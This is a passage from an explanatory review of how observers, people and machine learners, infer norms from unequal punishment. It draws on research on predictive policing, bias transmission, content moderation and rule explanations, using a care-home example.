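The correction accounts only for unequal attention. If the nurses saw every channel change but let most of those by permanent staff go unpunished, adjusting for where the nurses looked would leave the record at 80 to 20.

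Researchers disagree about how well the urn describes real policing, which involves many patrols and crime rates that may respond to them. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute. In a 2016 simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, Lum and Isaac found that predictive software would keep sending police to minority and low-income neighbourhoods. Brantingham and colleagues later ran a randomised trial in which human analysts chose the patrol areas on some days and an algorithm did on others. They found no significant difference between the two in the racial makeup of arrests. But the trial did not measure where patrols would concentrate after long use, and it could show only that the algorithm was no worse than analysts who may themselves have been biased.

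Relying on victims' reports may not help either. When Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, the software predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police.

Semsar and colleagues ran a 300-day simulation using crime records from Baltimore. They compared a predictive system, PredPol, with older software that maps recent hot spots. PredPol generally spread patrols more fairly across neighbourhoods over the whole period, but its distribution became less equal over time in every scenario. The older software's distribution also became less equal in 75% of scenarios when it used only recent records and in 37.5% when it used a longer history. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, and towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used records of all crimes. Inequality sometimes fell temporarily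 when reported crime moved elsewhere, which cannot happen in an urn model with fixed crime rates.

The simulation assumed that residents everywhere report crime equally often and that patrols don't deter crime. There is a strong case that selective attention can sustain a false difference, but because of these assumptions, it's still unclear how quickly this happens in a real city.

### Learning a preference by watching

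People can pick up another person's bias without noticing that the person is biased. *Transmission of social bias through observational learning* (Schultner, Lindström and colleagues, 2024) showed this in six experiments with 1,550 participants. In the first, 290 students each watched the recorded choices of an earlier participant, the demonstrator, in a sharing game. In each of up to 160 rounds, the demonstrator chose between two players, one from each of two groups, and the chosen player either shared a point or didn't. Demonstrators had read a favourable description of one group and an unfavourable description of the other, based on stereotypes of White and Black Americans. The students had read neither description, and the two groups shared equally often.

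When the students then chose players themselves, with a cash bonus at stake, they picked the favourably described group about 53% of the time, compared with 53.8% for the demonstrators. Students with more biased demonstrators tended to be more biased themselves, with a correlation of 0.29. The students also estimated that the demonstrators' preferred group had shared about 3.5 percentage points more often than the other, and they failed to notice that the demonstrators had preferred it. This is the first mistake in the care home, where an onlooker attributes unequal treatment to the behaviour of the people who receive it.

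A companion study, *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning*, found a similar group effect in observers who didn't know the stereotype (regression coefficient of 0.32, versus 0.30 in the first experiment).

The effect was larger when Schultner and colleagues showed 140 people only the more biased demonstrators. These demonstrators had chosen the favoured group 63.4% of the time, and the observers did so 61% of the time. Further experiments tested possible explanations:

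- Observers might simply have seen too little of the neglected group. But showing them how both players would have responded in each round did not reduce the bias.
- They might have assumed that a person had good reasons for choosing. The bias persisted when the experimenters attributed the choices to a computer picking at random.
- Beliefs about the demonstrator still mattered. The correlation between demonstrators' and observers' preferences was 0.51 when observers thought the demonstrator had scored well on a reasoning task, and 0.30 when they thought the demonstrator had scored badly.

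The first of these results is discouraging for the care home because an onlooker may see how both groups behave and still adopt the nurses' bias.

The experiments show people passing on a bias but not amplifying it. In the experiment with the more biased demonstrators, observers' preference for the favoured group deviated from an even split by about four-fifths as much as the demonstrators' did. If each generation passed on four-fifths of its bias, about a third would remain after five generations. Nobody has tested such a chain with this game, and thresholds or selective attention could restore the bias that each generation loses. The game also involved choosing partners rather than punishing them, so it provides only indirect evidence about how people learn from unequal punishment.

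### Classifiers that learn from human moderators

Content moderation provides more direct evidence of machines learning unequal enforcement. People label posts as offensive or acceptable, a classifier learns to predict the labels, and platforms use it to decide which posts to remove.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises the early research. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The same year, Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in every one. The human labels were part of the cause. When Sap and colleagues told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, they were less likely to call it offensive.

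*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries and found that they often treated the mere mention of a group, such as the word "black", as a sign of hate speech. The services flagged too many posts that argued against hatred and missed too many hateful posts that used coded language.

Platforms are now replacing such classifiers with language models that apply a written policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight of these models on 300 posts containing reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted communities also use among themselves with pride or affection. At least five community members had judged each post. The models' agreement with them ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for the slur reclaimed in Black communities, on which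 nearly every model did worse than chance. One model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use helped some models and hurt others. ShieldGemma's score for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but largely because it became more lenient towards all posts, including derogatory ones.

These results probably overstate the problem somewhat. Annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the community, whereas the models' basic prompt only defined the task. WildGuard was also built to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 are well behind the best models of late 2026.

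More capable systems don't necessarily help speakers of every language equally. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the vendor Tuteliq, tested how well five open systems could tell hateful posts from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew.

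All this is good evidence that moderation systems treat groups unequally and that the older classifiers learned to do so partly from human labels. It is weaker evidence that the systems amplify this inequality, because these audits didn't compare a system's inequality with that of its training labels. But many systems return a score, and a platform that removes every post above a fixed score may widen any gap the system has learned.

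### When the rule really does depend on the person

Sap and colleagues' annotators judged tweets in African American English less harshly when they knew more about the speaker. This finding counts against trying to prevent bias by hiding group membership from a learner. Some norms differ by role, and a learner that can't see roles will misread them. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message telling a 13-year-old, "don't tell your mum about our chats". The message is alarming from an unknown adult but innocent from an older sibling planning a surprise present.

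Suppose the care home's rule binds only staff, and residents may change the channel whenever they like. The nurses rebuke 98 of 100 channel changes by staff and, by mistake, one of 100 by residents. An observer that ignores roles sees 99 rebukes for 200 channel changes, almost the same as the 100 in 200 it saw when the nurses were biased, so it again concludes that the rule binds everyone. That conclusion was correct in the biased case but is wrong here, and a robot that acted on it would scold residents for something they are allowed to do.

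A better observer would track roles, estimate how readily people in each role are punished, and compare this with how often harmless acts are punished. The residents' rate of 1% is no higher than stray rebukes would produce, so the rule probably doesn't bind them. The permanent staff's rate of 20% in the earlier example was much higher than stray rebukes would produce, assuming these were rare, so the rule did bind them and the nurses were lenient.

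This comparison fails when bias is complete. If nurses never rebuke permanent staff, the observer sees the same rebukes as if the rule applied only to agency staff. The observer then needs other evidence, such as whether permanent staff change the channel openly or put the remote down and apologise when a nurse walks in.

Even a real difference between roles may be unfair, and Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish two levels of permission for using it. Under weak business necessity, a decision-maker may carry over an existing difference but not add to it. Under strong business necessity, the decision-maker may also add to it. If the care home allowed its robot only the weak kind, the robot could rebuke staff more often than residents by as much as the nurses do, but it couldn't use a threshold that widened the gap.

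## Making punishments easier to read

A short explanation from a nurse or a notice on the wall might show whether the nurses are biased or the rule exempts permanent staff. A group can give such information when it punishes someone, and a newcomer can look for it by asking or by testing a suspected rule.

### Giving a reason with the punishment

Suppose a colleague uses the remote during a programme and the nurse says, "Not now, they're watching this." Without the last three words, the rebuke would fit a ban on touching the remote and a ban on changing channels during programmes equally well. If nurses give the true reason nine times in ten and the other reason the rest of the time, those words favour the ban on changing channels by 9 to 1. But if nurses would say the same thing whatever they minded, because it sounds polite, the words don't change the odds.

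*Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013) tested whether punishment works better with a statement of the norm. Groups of four played 30 rounds of a game in which each member chose how many of 20 tokens to contribute to a common fund, and everyone saw what the others gave. In rounds 11 to 20, members of some groups could punish each other, paying 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. In other groups, they could send a free message saying how much people should contribute and giving a reason, such as "in this way we are all better off". A third set of groups could do both. The table gives average contributions for the twelve groups in each condition.

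| | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment only | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Message only | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Both | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

Members of groups that could both punish and send messages assigned 0.16 punishment points on average, compared with 1.24 in groups that could only punish, and their net earnings in rounds 11 to 20 were 31% higher. Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that people who only receive fines have to learn by trial and error what others expect. For five rounds, messages alone did about as well as messages with punishment, but then people stopped complying.

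The difference in contributions somewhat overstates the benefit. The punishment-only groups were already giving two tokens less before the conditions differed. That may be chance, but it is half of the gap in rounds 16 to 20. The large difference in punishment is more convincing. Since each message named an amount as well as a reason, the experiment can't show whether the reason mattered or people just needed a number to agree on. Andrighetto and colleagues cite an experiment by Janssen and colleagues that allowed freer communication. In that experiment, cooperation lasted longer after communication alone than after communication with punishment.

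A stated reason can identify the rule without showing that people enforce it fairly. If nurses mention the programme whenever they rebuke agency staff but ignore permanent staff who do the same thing, their reasons are true but their enforcement is unequal. Rewarding people for enforcement may also make their motives harder to judge. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) found that when third parties were paid to punish, the people they punished contributed less to others. Groups didn't anticipate this and chose to pay for severe punishment.

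### Explaining why a post disappeared

On Reddit, a discussion site with more than a million communities, volunteer moderators remove posts that break a community's rules, often without telling the author. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 users within hours of the removal of one of their posts. About 42% hadn't noticed the removal until the survey invitation arrived. Of the 849 who described their reactions in their own words, 37% didn't understand why the moderators had removed the post. Some supplied their own explanation, such as political bias among the moderators.

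The 40% of survey respondents who said they had received an explanation tended to consider the removal fairer and were slightly more willing to post again. But only about 8% of the users invited took part, and moderators may explain some kinds of removal more often than others, so the survey doesn't show that explanations caused the better attitudes.

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, used a sample of 32 million posts to study what users did after a post was removed. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of another removal, and explanations from human moderators lowered the odds no more than those from bots. These users also posted less, so some may have become more cautious without understanding the rule any better.

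The effect on onlookers is less encouraging. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, studied nearly 10,000 users of two large communities who had commented in a discussion where a moderator publicly explained a removal. They compared these users with others who had similar histories but hadn't commented in any such discussion. Over the next six months, the onlookers made about 0.45 more posts a day in one community and 0.03 more in the other, but the share of their posts that moderators removed didn't change.

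Onlookers may have learned the one rule they saw explained but kept breaking others, and a count of all removals could easily fail to show that learning. Some may have left the discussion before the explanation appeared. The study also had no group that saw unexplained removals, so it can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the removal itself.

*Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a later study by Shan and Qiu that did find that users learn from other people's removals. Among about 10,000 users in 40 communities, users broke fewer rules after losing a post, especially if they received an explanation. Seeing other people's posts removed strengthened the effect. The two results are compatible if users pay little attention to other people's removals until they lose a post of their own.

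More elaborate explanations don't always help. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million removals on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Users counted as compliant if they neither sharply reduced their posting nor kept having posts removed at an unusually high rate. Elaborate explanations were associated with less resistance to routine removals but could backfire after serious violations, where appeals to the good of the community worked better. Compliance was highest after messages from bots, and users withdrew most after messages from an account shared by the whole moderation team. Bots may handle simpler violations, though, so the higher compliance doesn't necessarily mean their messages are clearer.

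An explanation can also help people evade a rule. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha point out that users who know which words a filter detects may spell them differently. Moderators would then remove fewer of their posts even though the users hadn't accepted the norm.

### Frowns and warnings

Onlookers could learn more if people reacted to more violations, and reacting is easier when the reaction is mild. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, included mild reactions in a simulated pandemic with 100 reinforcement learners. Visibly ill agents were supposed to keep out of the park, the café and the clinic. Healthy agents could force them into quarantine, tell them what punishment to expect, or hint at disapproval by acting coldly. Other agents in the same place saw these reactions and could learn from them.

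In the society that used only quarantine, agents imposed it with 38% probability. In the three mixed societies, they imposed quarantine with 20% probability and a milder reaction with 18% probability. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Reactions available | Infected agents who stay home | Vaccinated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 82% | 41% |
| Quarantine only | 96% | 37% | 20% |
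| Quarantine and messages | 95% | 35% | 21% |
| Quarantine and expressed emotion | 95% | 33% | 29% |
| Quarantine and hints | 99% | 94% | 2% |

Agents replaced nearly half of the quarantines with messages and got almost the same results.

The success of hints is weaker evidence about how agents infer norms. In every society with enforcement, nearly all infected agents stayed at home. The large differences between societies were in vaccination, which no norm required. The settings also favoured hints, because agents treated a hint as both unpleasant and a warning of punishment, but a message only as a warning. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021) had earlier found in *Noe* that emotional reactions to queue-jumping increased compliance among simulated shoppers. In both simulations, agents always expressed themselves honestly and understood each other's reactions.

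People do neither reliably. Someone may be cold towards a colleague because of an old quarrel, and the colleague may not notice.

If people frown at 20% of harmless acts but rebuke only 1%, and each response nearly always follows a violation, then a frown multiplies the odds that a norm exists by about 5 and a rebuke by about 98. Three independent frowns would then be slightly more informative than one rebuke, but not if the three people frowned because they saw each other do it.

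### Asking about a rule, or breaking it to find out

A newcomer who can't interpret a frown could ask what it means. As in the simulated park, though, the person who answers may lie or pass on a mistake. People may also resent the question. One Reddit user told Jhaver, Appling and colleagues about politely asking moderators how to avoid another removal and getting a one-sentence reply that didn't help. A well-meant answer can also mislead. A nurse who doesn't know whether staff may use the remote may say "better not", which the newcomer may take as confirmation of a ban.

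Testing a rule avoids relying on someone else's account of it. The newcomer changes one feature of an act and keeps the rest the same. In one of the debates run by Wynn and colleagues, only a lightning bolt was required, but the members also habitually used a star and two unusual words. If the newcomer knew that exactly one of the four was required, it could find out which in two messages:

1. Send a message with only the lightning bolt and the star. If the members share their reasoning, one of these is the required marker. If they refuse, it is one of the two words.
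2. Send a message with only one of the two remaining candidates, and see whether the members respond.

On average, one of the two messages would draw a refusal, so the newcomer would lose access to the members' reasoning once and could then stop copying the other three markers. The contrastive module doesn't design messages to separate the possibilities this way. In the experiment, chance determines whether the newcomer watches or takes part in a given round. Wynn and colleagues leave modules that make this choice themselves to future work.

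Tests can be worthwhile even when punishment is severe. Suppose a suspected rule has an even chance of existing and obeying it costs 1 point each time. If it exists, people punish every violation by 50 points, and there are no stray punishments. On a single occasion, the newcomer should obey. If the same choice will come up *N* times, always obeying costs *N* points. Breaking the rule once costs nothing further if it doesn't exist. If it does, the newcomer loses 50 points and then obeys on the other *N* − 1 occasions. The expected cost of the test is therefore

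½ × (50 + *N* − 1),

which is less than *N* when *N* is above 49. A newcomer who expects to stay for a year should probably test the rule, and a visitor for the day should not.

When a group punishes few violations, a newcomer learns little from breaking a suspected rule once. If people punish a fifth of violations, the newcomer would have to break a real rule 14 times to have about a 96% chance of being punished at least once.

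The calculation also ignores how a test affects other people. Switching channels as a test may annoy a few residents, but nobody should test a rule about medication by breaking it. Other staff may also see a test as defiance, or copy it. When a test could do harm, the newcomer can wait to see whether someone else is punished for an act that only some of the possible rules forbid.

### Institutions that say what counts as a violation

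A group can spare newcomers much of this work by publishing its rules. Hadfield and Weingast proposed in 2012 that stable groups often rely on a classification institution, such as a chief, a council of elders or a court, which publicly sorts acts into punishable and not punishable. Ordinary members still do most of the punishing. *Normative Modules* describes the result as a correlated equilibrium, in which everyone acts on a shared signal and nobody gains by ignoring it while the others follow it. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who expects others to stop at red and go at green has good reason to do the same.

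A newcomer to such a group has to find out which institution people follow, which is much easier than inferring every rule separately. Suppose the care home has a manager's handbook and an old list on the kitchen wall, each covering 50 acts, and the staff follow one of them. If the handbook forbids an act that the list allows, one rebuke for that act multiplies the odds in favour of the handbook by about 98, at the rates Cranefield and colleagues used. The newcomer can then look up the other 49 acts.

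*Normative Modules* tests this with language-model agents in a simulated orchard. A newcomer harvests fruit among agents with fixed behaviour, while one or more institutions announce which kinds of harvesting they approve of. Agents with a component for reasoning about institutions were quicker than those without it to identify which institution the group followed, and better at ignoring one that nobody followed. The other agents' fixed behaviour made the task easier than it would be in a real group, which may follow an institution on some matters and ignore it on others.

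In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi et al. apply the idea to reinforcement learners. They add an "altar" to the environment, a visible feature that encodes which actions the group punishes, and compare independent learners with and without it. The name refers to the paper's idea that sacred places once served as authoritative sources of rules. An altar would still display a rule after everyone had stopped breaking it, unlike the public record of zaps that Vinitsky and colleagues used. It might therefore help with the forgetting that Vinitsky and colleagues suspected in classifiers that kept training.

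Published rules are rarely complete, and people don't always enforce them as written. In the Reddit survey, 71% of users said the community displayed its rules. Among users who had noticed the rules, those who said they had read them before posting considered the removal less fair. Some users insisted they had followed every rule and lost the post anyway. Others took part in so many communities that they couldn't keep up with all the rules.

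The care home's handbook might say that no staff member may change the channel during a programme. An onlooker who then sees nurses rebuke only agency staff has reason to suspect bias, but still needs to check whether anyone follows the handbook. If the staff have long agreed that permanent employees are exempt, the handbook is out of date, and a robot that enforced it would rebuke people for something the group allows.
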